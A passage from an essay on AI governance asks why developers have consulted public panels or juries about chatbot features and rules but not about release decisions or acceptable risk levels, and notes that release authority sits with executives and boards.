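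Ordinary caution is a bigger reason why developers haven't begun by asking panels about releases. A company can test a rule about a chatbot's tone on a few users and easily reverse it, but a bad release decision could cost billions or endanger people. Jurors might also need to see confidential test results. These are good reasons to start with something else, but they don't explain why no developer has asked a panel how much risk is acceptable in general. Jurors could answer that question without confidential information, and it isn't tied to a launch date.

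The teams that ran these exercises may also have asked about features and rules, rather than releases, because they could change a product feature or propose a new rule. OpenAI's researchers had to take even modest amendments to the Model Spec through an internal review. They could not have offered the public a say over a release, because that decision belongs to the chief executive and the board. A developer's jury on releases would therefore need a much more senior sponsor than the research teams that have done most of the consulting so far.
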